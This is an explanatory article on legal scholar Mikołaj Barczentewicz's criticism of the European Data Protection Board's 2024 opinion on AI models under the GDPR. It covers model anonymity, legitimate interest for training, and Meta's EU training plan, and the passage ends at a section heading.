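# Mikołaj Barczentewicz on the European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models

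## The regulators' opinion and Barczentewicz's commentary on it

On 17 December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the European Union's privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The opinion sets out how regulators should apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, to companies that train AI models on information about people and companies that use the finished models. Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a legal scholar at the University of Surrey in England, took part in the consultation beforehand and criticised the opinion soon after it came out. He has returned to it several times since, lately in the debate over the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR and other data laws.

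### What the GDPR requires

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A forum post counts if someone could realistically work out who wrote it, and a fact about a person is still personal data after that person has put it on a public web page. The law applies to almost anyone who "processes" personal data, which includes collecting, storing, copying and using it. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process the data.

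A controller first needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows necessary processing without consent unless the person's interests outweigh the controller's. Article 9 forbids processing especially sensitive data, such as data on health, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, unless one of a short list of exceptions also applies.

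The controller also has to tell people what it does with their data, collect no more than it needs, and respond when they ask to see, correct or erase what it holds. Under Article 21, they can object to processing based on legitimate interest. The controller must be able to prove to a regulator that it has complied, so a company with poor records can face penalties even if it handled the data properly. Each member state has a data protection authority that investigates and punishes breaches (Germany has regional ones too). The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

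Lawmakers wrote these rules before large language models existed, and applying them to such models is awkward. Developers gather text from news sites, social media, forums and personal websites, often by web scraping, which means using software to copy public pages in bulk. Much of the text is about people, so copying it is already processing, and developers need a legal basis for it. Consent is hardly practical, because developers have no contact with most of the people who appear in the text.

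Regulators also have to decide whether a trained model itself contains personal data. During training, the model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the training text well. Nobody can read a list of names and facts from the weights, but researchers have in some cases extracted training text, including personal details, from finished models, and users sometimes get such details by accident. If the model does contain personal data, a company that downloads and runs it is processing those data too, although it never saw the original pages.

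### From the Irish request to the opinion

On 4 September 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission put these problems to the board under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, which lets any national authority, the board's chair or the European Commission request an opinion on a matter of general application. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald noted in *All I want for Christmas is…an EDPB opinion* that the Irish regulator had never used this power before. The regulator had good reason to involve the other authorities. A business that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its European base, which for Meta is Ireland, and the regulator said in its request that the national authorities had no common position on AI models.

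The board has eight weeks to issue an opinion of this kind, and its chair can add six more if the matter is complex. The file was complete on 13 September, and the chair, Anu Talus, extended the deadline to shortly before Christmas. According to the EDPB's press release, the board in the meantime held an event for stakeholders and exchanged views with the EU AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the rules for general-purpose AI models.

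That event took place on 5 November 2024, and Barczentewicz published a report on it the same day, *Should the GDPR Prohibit AI?* (2024). The first session dealt with whether a trained model still contains personal data and how to test for it. The second dealt with legitimate interest as a legal basis for training and running a model. Industry representatives and civil-society groups disagreed on nearly everything of substance, and some campaigners would have allowed no personal data at any stage of AI development or use. Barczentewicz thought this would amount to a ban, at least on large language models.

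The board adopted the opinion six weeks later, and the press release followed on 18 December.

### The four questions

The Irish regulator had asked four questions, all but the third with sub-questions. In plain words, they and the board's answers run as follows.

1. Does a model trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data? No: regulators must judge each model separately, and it counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant.
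2. How can a developer that relies on legitimate interest show that this basis is appropriate for training, both for data from its own users and for data from elsewhere? It must name a lawful and specific interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not override it.
3. How can a company show the same once the model is in use? The same three steps apply, with attention to the risks that arise in use.
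4. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, does that make later use of the model unlawful? It can, if the model still contains personal data, but it should not if the developer has made the model anonymous.

The Irish regulator's first question was whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous in all cases. The board's "no" means only that some are not, and developers can still show that theirs are anonymous.

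The board also did not favor consent over legitimate interest. It repeated that the GDPR does not rank the legal bases, and it gave two examples of interests that could qualify: developing a conversational assistant for users and improving threat detection in an information system. The opinion does not flatly prohibit AI training, but it does not give developers permission either, because nearly every answer depends on a case-by-case assessment by the competent authority. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, led its news report on the opinion with this discretion. The board explained that the request was broad, the models diverse and the technology quick to change.

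### Legal force and limits

An opinion under Article 64(2) does not bind companies or courts, and companies keep their existing duties under the GDPR. The board addressed this opinion to the national authorities, who "should take utmost account of" it when they investigate. The board described the text as a framework of general considerations, not an exhaustive guide.

The opinion carries more weight for the authorities than the word "opinion" suggests, because Article 65 provides a way to enforce it. If an authority does not follow an opinion of the board, another authority concerned or the Commission can refer the matter back to the board, which then issues a binding decision. In *The Digital Omnibus Won't Work Without Enforcement Reform*, Barczentewicz shows how much a binding decision can change with an example from a different kind of dispute. The Irish regulator had proposed to fine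 WhatsApp about €30 million, and the board directed it to increase the fine to €225 million.

Whether a company can challenge one of the board's texts in court depends on whether the text is binding. In February 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in the WhatsApp case that companies can challenge the board's binding decisions. Meta had also sued over an earlier opinion, on services that make users choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying a fee. In 2025 the General Court, the court below, dismissed that case because the opinion "does not produce binding legal effects" for third parties. Meta's appeal was still pending in June 2026. The ruling concerned a different opinion, but its reasoning would apply equally to the one on AI models. Barczentewicz objects that this reasoning is formalistic. He argues that the authorities set their priorities by the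 board's texts and national courts cite them as authoritative, so a company that departs from them runs a real risk whatever their legal status.

The board also acknowledged that it did not analyse the rules on automated decisions, using data for a new purpose, impact assessments or data protection by design. The most serious omission for developers is the prohibition on processing sensitive data in Article 9. The board cited a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that if a mixed set of data is collected in bulk and the items cannot be separated at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception applies. Any large scrape of the web will contain such items. A developer could therefore satisfy all three steps of the legitimate interest test and still lack an exception under Article 9.

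### Barczentewicz and his texts

The University of Surrey's page *Dr Mikolaj Barczentewicz* lists him as Associate Professor in Law, whose fields are technology law, UK and EU public law and legal philosophy. He has a doctorate from Oxford, and his academic publications range from judicial review in Britain to market abuse in crypto-assets. He is also senior scholar of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US-based policy research centre, according to ICLE's page *Mikołaj Barczentewicz*. Before he became an academic, he practised law in Warsaw, including EU and competition law.

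ICLE submits formal comments on EU legislation, and Barczentewicz wrote its March 2026 comments on the GDPR, so he is not purely an observer of that law. Lawfare's author page *Mikołaj Barczentewicz* discloses that he has consulted for companies with an interest in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms.

His texts that bear on the opinion, in order:

- June 2024: in a survey of AI and EU privacy law, Barczentewicz named privacy and intellectual property as two possible legal obstacles to AI in Europe that still lacked an adequate answer.
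- 5 November 2024: his report of the stakeholder event, with his own contributions to both sessions.
- Turn of 2024 to 2025: *The EDPB's AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, his direct reply. Its opening words, "Just before Christmas", place it in the last days of December or soon after.
- Early 2025: *A serious target for improving EU regulation*, which repeats the criticism and adds a proposal for a new tribunal.
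- May 2025: an article on Meta's plan to start training AI on its European users' public posts on 27 May. Barczentewicz wrote it the day after the Irish regulator had published a statement on Meta's added safeguards.
- March 2026: *The Digital Omnibus Won't Work Without Enforcement Reform*, an edited excerpt from the ICLE comments, in which he uses the opinion as his example of guidance that gives businesses no assurance.
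- 11 June 2026: *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, on a draft by the member states that would have dropped the Commission's clause on legitimate interest for AI. The opinion, he argued, would then remain the de facto framework.
- 30 July 2026: *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, on the reopened negotiations and on new EDPB guidelines about anonymous data.

The member states agreed on a joint position in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. Barczentewicz's commentary on the Omnibus predates that agreement, at least on Truth on the Market, the law and economics blog that published the June and July pieces. At the start of December 2026, his author page there, *The Archives*, listed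 nothing later on GDPR reform.

In his direct reply, Barczentewicz described the opinion as of "very limited usefulness", gave his reasons in a few paragraphs, and spent most of the text on how the authorities use their enforcement powers and who should hold them. He did not discuss when a model is anonymous, the three steps on legitimate interest, or the consequences of unlawful training. He calls the underlying fault "privacy myopia", meaning that the authorities pursue data protection and treat every other interest as someone else's concern. He applied the phrase to the opinion again in *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR* (2025).

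His views on the separate legal questions come mostly from the November report. He made those arguments six weeks before the board adopted its opinion, in answer to campaigners and other participants in the room. He had not yet seen the board's reasoning, so his arguments are not replies to it, even where they conflict with the opinion.

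## Whether a trained model contains personal data, and what follows if it was trained unlawfully

Everyone in this debate agrees that the GDPR covers training on text about people, but they disagree about whether the finished model contains personal data. A developer's scraper might copy a page from a public forum where a woman wrote about her divorce under her own name. If the weights of a model trained on that page contain her data, she may be able to demand access or erasure from every company that runs a copy of the model. If they don't, then after training the GDPR covers only what users type into a system built on the model and what the system produces.

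### The Hamburg regulator's case that models store no personal data

In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the position most favorable to developers. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* begins with how a model takes in text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, fragments usually shorter than a word, and turns each into a number. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training the model learns how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. After "Mü", for instance, "ller" comes more often than "he", which would make the German word for effort. HmbBfDI concludes that the name as such is nowhere in the model. It also rejects the comparison with encrypted text, because no key can restore a training set from the weights the way a key restores encrypted text in full.

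The Court of Justice has treated many kinds of code as personal data, including IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. HmbBfDI reads each of these as standing for a particular person or something that belongs to one. It argues that a token does not, and that the statistical link between "Mü" and "ller" reflects a pattern in German and contains no information about any individual Mia Müller. On this view, the stored numbers do not "relate to" a person at all, so how easily someone could identify her no longer matters.

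HmbBfDI knew that researchers had extracted training text from models, but it had a second argument. It said that an output can match the training data by coincidence, and that an attacker can rule this out only by comparing the output with the original data, which developers rarely publish. The Court of Justice disregards means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and HmbBfDI thought extraction attacks might be both. It concluded that merely storing a language model is not processing, and that people's rights of access, correction and erasure apply to inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. It still advised companies to install filters against extraction. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar result in October 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

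The point about tokens doesn't show that a model contains no personal data, since a printed sentence can relate to a person even though none of its letters does on its own. HmbBfDI's better claim is that training turns individual facts into general patterns, which experiments can test.

### The EDPB's anonymity test

The EDPB concluded that storing information as model parameters does not by itself make it anonymous. Information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, "represented through mathematical objects", and someone may be able to extract it. Some models can never count as anonymous, because their purpose is to supply personal data from the training set. The board's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic that person's voice.

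Any other model is anonymous only if it meets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions apply to "any data subject", so a low average likelihood across the training set is not enough if one person remains exposed. In an earlier paragraph of the opinion, the board worded the test more strictly and told authorities to look for evidence that the data "cannot" be extracted.

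To judge both likelihoods, the authority has to ask which methods of extraction the developer, or anyone else, is "reasonably likely" to try. That standard comes from the GDPR's recitals and covers the cost and time an attempt would take, the available technology, and any additional information the person could get. An internal model that only employees can reach may need less testing than one that anybody can download, since an unknown number of people will try unknown methods on a public model.

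It is for the developer to produce the evidence. The board's list, which it calls non-exhaustive, includes:

- how the developer chose its sources, and what personal data it filtered out before training;
- training methods that reduce memorisation, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the result;
- audits, and tests against known attacks, including attempts to establish whether a given person's record was in the training set;
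- records of all this, down to the ratio of training data to parameters.

No item on the list is conclusive. Withstanding known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If the authority cannot confirm from the records that the measures worked, it may treat that alone as a breach.

### Memorisation as storage

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), of the University of Tübingen, go further in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. They argue that language models routinely memorise some of their training data, and that a model from which someone can retrieve memorised personal data is itself personal data. Uploading such a model to a sharing site like Hugging Face would then need a legal basis, as training it did.

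They reply to Hamburg and Copenhagen that a JPEG file is also unreadable to the naked eye, yet nobody doubts that a photograph of a face is personal data. They add that a model, unlike a statistical report, answers questions about a named individual, and that an output can be personal data even if it is partly wrong.

Their fourth reply is an experiment on GPT-J 6B, an open model with six billion parameters. The model completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". The researchers then edited the weights so that the model answered "Macron". The edit worked for the original wording and didn't change the answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower, but a differently worded question about the president still produced "Trump". Because they could alter the fact by editing the weights, they infer that the weights contained it. The partial failure shows how hard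 it would be to erase a fact.

Nolte and colleagues chose a president to avoid exposing anyone less known. This limits what the experiment can show, because a president's name is among the most repeated facts on the web, while the woman on the forum appears once. They also cite an estimate that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training data word for word, with higher rates for larger models and for repeated text. This share of text does not translate into a share of people. Their legal conclusion is more cautious than their title because it applies only where extraction is reasonably likely. They too would assess that case by case, though they consider the board's test "a very high bar to clear".

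### Barczentewicz on outputs and outliers

At the November 2024 event, Barczentewicz argued that personal data in a model's answer do not show that the model contained them, because the user may have supplied them in the prompt. The law firm VISCHER had made the same point a few months earlier in *Language models with and without personal data*, using the example of a user who asks for a love letter to a named woman from Manchester. Nolte and colleagues also accept it, and set aside the case of a user who has a model check the spelling in a CV.

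The model's answer may also be a guess. Asked about "John Smith", the model will treat the person as a man, and given a job title, it may estimate a year of birth from the seniority the title implies. Barczentewicz argues that such an answer looks like a record about somebody but comes from statistical probability.

He then granted an exception. Information about public figures occurs so often in the training data that the weights come to represent it, and a suitable prompt retrieves it. The same can happen with information about people who are not famous but appear on many websites. In *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism* he gives himself as an example. He does not think of himself as a public person in the traditional sense, yet models can output information about him that his prompts do not imply. This exception is hard to reconcile with HmbBfDI's account,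 in which training leaves only general patterns.

Barczentewicz thought that testing a finished model could not show how common such cases are. Testers can try names, or use one of the documented "magic" prompts that sometimes make a model reproduce training text, but at best they will find isolated examples, without learning whether these are incidental or part of something broader.

Another participant replied that regulators should look at the outliers, and mentioned a journalist who had reported on criminal cases and whom a model later associated with crime. Barczentewicz objected that on this view a tiny number of cases would bring a model with hundreds of billions of parameters under the GDPR. He added that the same reasoning would leave very little of life outside the GDPR, which would then risk being "the law of nothing".

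He proposed regulating what developers do instead. Large developers already filter likely names and dates of birth out of their training data, and he thought demanding perfect removal would be disproportionate. He preferred standards of behavior to numerical targets, and wanted to hold developers accountable during development rather than test the finished product. In the later essay, he lists practices already in use at major American and European developers, including using synthetic training data and teaching models to refuse questions about private individuals.

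He said that none of this settles whether the GDPR treats the weights as a store of personal data. He called that "a separate legal question" and said it may matter whether any processing of personal data is merely incidental to training and using a model. He has since praised the Hamburg paper without adopting its conclusion. In *The New French Way of AI Policy*, from early 2025, he rates the French regulator's guidelines on AI as the best he has seen in the EU, except for "the famous Hamburg paper", which he notes was much narrower in scope. In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, from May 2025, he calls the Hamburg paper "very pragmatic" but still qualifies his own argument with "assuming that a trained model contains personal data".

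The argument about prompts holds up well and is compatible with the board's test, because the test counts only data about people in the training set. The argument about guesses is weaker. A guess about John Smith in general isn't about any particular person, but if the user adds an employer and a town, and the John Smith they describe was in the training data, a wrong year of birth may still be information about him. The board expressly mentions inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred statistically.

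Barczentewicz's objection to outliers is about consequences, and the text of the GDPR gives it little support. The definition of personal data sets no minimum quantity, so the law covers even a file with one person's address in it. A developer has a stronger argument under the "reasonably likely" standard, because a rare fact that takes great effort to extract may not count. Most of the evidence the board lists is already about conduct, but Barczentewicz would make good conduct the standard itself, while the board treats it only as evidence that the model contains no personal data.

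### What extraction research and the courts add

Both sides can cite the best-known measurement of extraction. Milad Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to emit other text, some of it copied from its training data. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's training set, so they compared the output with about nine terabytes of public web text. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for roughly $200 in queries. Of the outputs they tested for personal details, 16.9% contained memorised ones, such as contact information. When an output appeared to contain personal details, they were usually genuine.

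So outsiders can find much more than isolated examples, and they can measure a rate. But that rate is per output, under one attack on one model that OpenAI has long since replaced. It does not show how many of the people in the training data are exposed, and Barczentewicz is right on that narrower point. HmbBfDI adds that the $200 covered only the queries, not the researchers' time and expertise or the comparison.

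Barczentewicz, though, was speaking of the stage at which only the weights are accessible, and HmbBfDI's argument from disproportionate effort depends largely on the attacker not having the training data. A developer has that data, so it can pick people from it, prompt the model about each, and count how often the output matches. This would not catch everything, but it makes the board's demand for evidence more reasonable for a developer than for a company that merely downloaded the model.

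The Court of Justice's judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* bears on that difference. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte. The court held that such coded data are not always personal data for everyone. They may not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying who wrote the comments. They were personal data for the SRB, and its duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments.

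Applied to AI, this suggests that one model could be personal data for the developer and anonymous for a customer who reaches it only through a filtered interface. VISCHER had argued for something close to this in 2024, namely that one should judge from the standpoint of the people who write the prompts and see the answers. The judgment does not rescue Hamburg's broader thesis. The court also held that a personal opinion relates to its author by its nature, and it said nothing about neural networks. (The Commission drew on the ruling for the new definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus.)

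Copyright courts have come closer to the technical question of whether a model contains its training data, and they disagree. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights do not store or reproduce them. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics, and the court found it irrelevant that the models held them only as probabilities. Hacker (2026), a law professor, describes the rulings as divergent and the question about personal data as structurally parallel.

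The parallel with copyright is useful but loose. The copyright question is whether the model reproduces a work, while the data protection question is whether it holds information about a person, which can be as little as a date of birth. A model could therefore reproduce no protected work and still hold personal data. The Munich ruling weakens HmbBfDI's argument more than the London ruling supports it, because it is a German ruling and rejects the step from "only probabilities" to "not stored". In *Do LLMs actually store data?* the law firm Simmons & Simmons connects the issue to companies that build on other developers' models and need to know who must ensure that those models comply with the GDPR. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, had by then also moved away from Hamburg's view of the facts. When it opened a consultation in July 2025, it said that language models can reproduce personal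 information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

### When the training was unlawful

Suppose the developer that copied the woman's forum post had no legal basis for training a model on it, and an insurance company wants to use that model in a customer chatbot. The EDPB considered three situations.

If the developer runs the chatbot itself, with a model that still contains personal data, authorities have to decide case by case whether training and use serve separate purposes, and how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of the use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for the chatbot, the unlawful training counts in the balancing of interests, for instance because the people in the data would not have expected this further use.

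If the insurer obtains the model and runs it, each company is responsible for its own processing. The insurer should have appropriately assessed whether the developer trained the model unlawfully, including where the data came from, whether they were leaked, and whether a regulator or court has already found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people whose data were used, the more thorough the check must be. For AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the provider must declare that the system complies with data protection law, but an authority need not accept the declaration as proof. The board said authorities should take the insurer's check into account, but did not say that a proper check is enough to protect the insurer. The insurer may not be able to check much, because developers seldom disclose their training data in full.

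If the developer instead made the model anonymous before anyone used it, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The insurer needs its own legal basis for processing the new personal data that customers type into the chatbot, but the developer's breach does not make that processing unlawful. These conclusions depend on the model passing the anonymity test, and the board warned that asserting anonymity is not enough.

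In all three situations an authority can still act against the original training. It can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset or of the model itself. The measure must be proportionate, given factors such as the gravity of the breach, the risk to people, and what is technically and financially feasible. The authority may also consider that the developer could retrain the model. An order to erase the data would also stop the developer from using the data in its chatbot. National law can be stricter. The board noted that Italy's data protection code bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

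heise online's *EU data protection directive on AI*, a German news report on the opinion, emphasised that bans remained possible. It quoted the privacy group noyb, which summarised the board's message as "if you comply with the law, everything is fine" and added that, as far as it knew, none of the big AI companies did.

HmbBfDI had discussed almost the same example five months earlier and reached the simpler answer that only the developer is responsible for breaches during training, and that they do not make it unlawful for another company or a public authority to use the model. This follows from its premise that the model stores no personal data. In effect, HmbBfDI treats every language model the way the board treats one that a developer has proved to be anonymous, so the insurer would not need to investigate how the model was trained.

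Barczentewicz says little about unlawful training in his commentary on the opinion. In his November 2024 report, he lists it among the topics of the second session but doesn't give his own view. His later objection to deleting trained models concerns people who opt out or withdraw consent.

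## Legitimate interest as the legal basis for training

Private developers that scrape text usually rely on legitimate interest because consent is hardly practical. The EDPB explained how they can show that this basis applies in its answer to the Irish regulator's second question. Barczentewicz agrees with more of this part of the opinion than one would expect from his overall verdict. He argues mostly against privacy groups and German regulators who wanted stricter rules than the board adopted.

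### The three steps

The developer must pass all three steps. First, its interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, so a vague idea for a future product is not enough. The interest may be purely commercial.

Second, training on personal data must be necessary. The EDPB asks whether the training serves the interest and whether a less intrusive method would serve it just as well. The developer fails this step if a model that involves no personal data would be enough. At the November 2024 event, several participants wanted to treat synthetic data and similar measures as part of necessity, because a developer that fails the necessity step never reaches the balancing step. Barczentewicz doubted that EU law separates the two steps so clearly.

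Third, the authority weighs the developer's interest against the interests of the people in the data. For the woman who wrote about her divorce on a public forum, it would consider how private the post is, how the developer handled it and what harm could follow. Large-scale scraping counts heavily against a developer that lacks good safeguards. The board also warned that people who can't keep their words out of training sets may censor themselves.

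Whether a developer can rely on legitimate interest depends heavily on what the person whose data it uses could reasonably expect. Under Recital 47, part of the GDPR's introductory text, this means what she could expect at "the time and in the context of the collection" of the data. The board's list of relevant facts includes whether the data were public, whether she gave them to the developer directly, what privacy settings the site offered, and whether she knows they are online. A sentence about AI in a privacy policy is not enough to establish that she could expect the training.

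A developer can add safeguards if the balance of interests seems to go against it, but measures that the GDPR already requires don't count. The board suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, leaving some time between collection and training so that people can react, and obeying robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants automated crawlers to avoid. In paragraph 102, the board also suggests an unconditional opt-out before processing starts. This is more generous than Article 21, which requires people to give grounds relating to their own situation and lets the controller refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue.

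The board did not say how many safeguards are enough. Within six months Meta's plan put the question to several regulators and a court.

### Meta's plan and the Cologne judgment

Meta told the Irish regulator in March 2024 that it wanted to train its language model on public content from adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It announced a start date of 26 June 2024, but paused the plan when the regulator raised concerns. The regulator requested the board's opinion that September, partly because of this case. Meta later proposed a revised plan to start on 27 May 2025.

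The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published six days before that date, lists Meta's changes: longer notice for users, a simpler objection form, and updated measures for removing identifying details and filtering the model's output. The regulator did not expressly approve the plan. It said it would keep monitoring and required a report, due in October 2025, on how well the safeguards worked. Barczentewicz read the statement as implying that the regulator did not object, even to Meta's reliance on legitimate interest.

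Hamburg's regulator was less satisfied and sent Meta a "hearing letter", which can open an urgency procedure under Article 66 of the GDPR. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training* that the procedure could have stopped Meta from training on older user data in Germany for up to three months. Barczentewicz found the move puzzling, given the regulator's earlier paper on language models.

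Meanwhile a consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The court refused it on 23 May 2025, a day after the hearing. Because these were interim proceedings, the judges made only a summary assessment and could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. Meta had to show only that its factual claims were probably true. The organisation had also limited its case to first-party data, which here meant the public content in users' own accounts.

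The court readily accepted Meta's stated interest in offering an assistant that would answer questions in chats, plan holidays and draft texts, adapted to regional habits. On necessity, the consumer organisation argued that Meta could train on anonymous or synthetic data, or only on users' conversations with its AI, and that it had to justify every data point. The judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. They reasoned that, since the board had accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for training, courts must not set conditions that nobody can meet. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) nevertheless warns other companies against treating the judgment as general permission, because Meta had been able to show that it examined alternatives such as synthetic data.

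In the balancing, the court gave the most weight to the fact that anyone could already read these posts and find them through search engines, so training exposed people to little that was new. Meta had also removed direct identifiers, and users had about six weeks to object or to make their posts private. The judges admitted that someone who appears in another person's post depends on that person to object, and that schools, clubs and companies could not object for their accounts at all. They still thought serious harm unlikely, because a detail that occurs only once in so much data will probably not resurface in an answer.

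On 27 May Hamburg's data protection authority dropped its plan, in agreement with the other German authorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information decided against initiating*, it concluded that a procedure for Germany alone was the wrong way to resolve differences between European regulators, who planned to evaluate Meta's approach jointly. In heise online's *Data protection officer finds Meta's AI training with user data "unbelievable"*, Germany's federal commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, calls the Cologne decision "inappropriate" and the Irish position "misguided". But Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told Computer Weekly that if even Meta could rely on legitimate interest, many other companies probably could too.

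The refusal of an injunction does not decide the main case. The privacy group noyb pointed out that Meta could face damages claims from up to 400 million users if it eventually loses, and said it was planning its own EU-wide case. In the foreword and summary of its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Irish Data Protection Commission does not say what Meta's October report showed. It lists three new inquiries for 2025, including one into AI training by the social network X but none into Meta.

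### The public's interest in information

At the November 2024 event, Barczentewicz argued that developers should be able to have interests other than profit weighed in their favour. He said the GDPR has to fit Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which governs how far the law may limit one right to protect others, and that freedom of expression and information is among those rights. He modelled his argument on the search-engine cases. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man wanted Google to stop listing old newspaper notices about his debts under his name. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, stressed how search engines help people find and spread information. Barczentewicz expects AI tools to become even more important than search engines, and thinks that a reading of the GDPR that ignores their role in finding and spreading information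 would breach the Charter.

*Google Spain* is an awkward precedent for him, because the court did not follow its Advocate General. It held that a person's rights generally override both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information through that person's name, unless the person's role in public life justifies the interference. The remedy was also easier, because Google can drop a link from the results for one name and leave the page online, whereas a developer can't yet remove one post from a trained model as precisely. The board's worry about self-censorship also means that freedom of expression counts against training as well as for it.

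The court was concerned that a search for a name assembles a profile of that person. Training on millions of posts does not single anyone out in this way, and this difference favors developers.

The board's opinion partly supports Barczentewicz's position. It says that AI models can help people exercise their rights to information and education, and that authorities may take benefits to the people concerned into account. But the board gave these examples when discussing the use of models, and did not say how much weight an authority examining training can give to future public benefits. The judges in Cologne do not appear to have relied on this argument. They described Meta's purpose as mainly commercial, and gave it extra weight because of the EU's stated aim in the AI Act of becoming a leader in trustworthy AI.

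### Consent from a company's own users

Meta can notify each of its users and offer them a form in the app, but a company that scrapes the same posts from outside cannot. Barczentewicz concludes that legitimate interest should be easier to rely on for first-party data, and he was irritated when participants at the event argued instead that a platform must ask its users for consent because it can. He called this an attempt to smuggle in a priority for consent that the GDPR does not contain. The requirement would also treat equal cases differently, because a platform would need consent for a post that its competitor could scrape without consent.

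By May 2025 his tone was sharper. He called the position "a bizarre contradiction" and suspected a strategy to require consent first for first-party data and then for everything else. He offered no direct evidence of this.

The necessity step offers his opponents a better argument than the one he attacks. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled on a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' data to sponsors. The court observed that the association could have informed its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. The board cites this passage in the opinion and notes that the less intrusive means available may depend on whether the controller has a direct relationship with the people whose data it uses. On this reading, there is a reason to treat platforms and scrapers differently, because only a platform can ask people first.

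It isn't decisive, since the board itself noted that the tennis case was about handing data to third parties. An alternative also has to work about as well, and a training set drawn only from people who actively agree would be much smaller and probably less representative. The Cologne judges took a view close to Barczentewicz's on scraping as a substitute for Meta's own data. They thought scraping would intrude more on people's rights because Meta's safeguards would not cover the people affected.

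Barczentewicz concedes in a footnote that his distinction is less clear than it looks. A Facebook post may describe a neighbor who has never had an account. For the neighbor, this is third-party data, and the notification goes to someone else. Meta therefore accepted objections from non-users, but they must first learn that posts about them may be used for training.

### Objecting before and after training

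Industry representatives at the event wanted people to object before training, because retraining a model for each later objection would be very expensive. Privacy advocates answered that this reverses the purpose of Article 21, which lets people object in order to stop processing that is already under way. An opt-out that closes before processing begins, they said, would leave nothing of that right. They added that companies that profit from AI should also pay for respecting people's rights.

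Barczentewicz sides with industry on the right to object. Meta let users and non-users object without giving reasons, which is more than Article 21 of the GDPR requires. He considers this a proportionate reading of the law as long as nobody has to delete a trained model. He thinks a strict reading of the words "no longer process" would ban the technology, because developers cannot yet remove one person's data from a finished model. Relying on consent instead would raise the same problem, because people can withdraw it.

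Barczentewicz is right that Meta followed the board's suggestion in paragraph 102. But the board offered the early opt-out as an additional safeguard, and said separately that developers must respect the right to object whenever they rely on legitimate interest. It did not say that the opt-out replaces that right. Article 21 also lets people object "at any time", and many will see a reason to do so only after a model has repeated something about them.

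A developer that receives a late objection has options between ignoring it and deleting the model. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), the Hamburg regulator HmbBfDI told users that they could object at any time. An objection made after training starts cannot undo finished training, but Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave the person's data out of later training, so that the information would gradually fade. The judges acknowledged that the difficulty of deletion seriously weakens a central right, but for interim purposes they found Meta's promise enough to reduce the danger of irreversible harm. A developer can also filter the model's output about someone who has objected. Barczentewicz's warning of a ban therefore applies to the most absolute reading of Article 21, and these measures offer an alternative.

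### Posts older than the announcement

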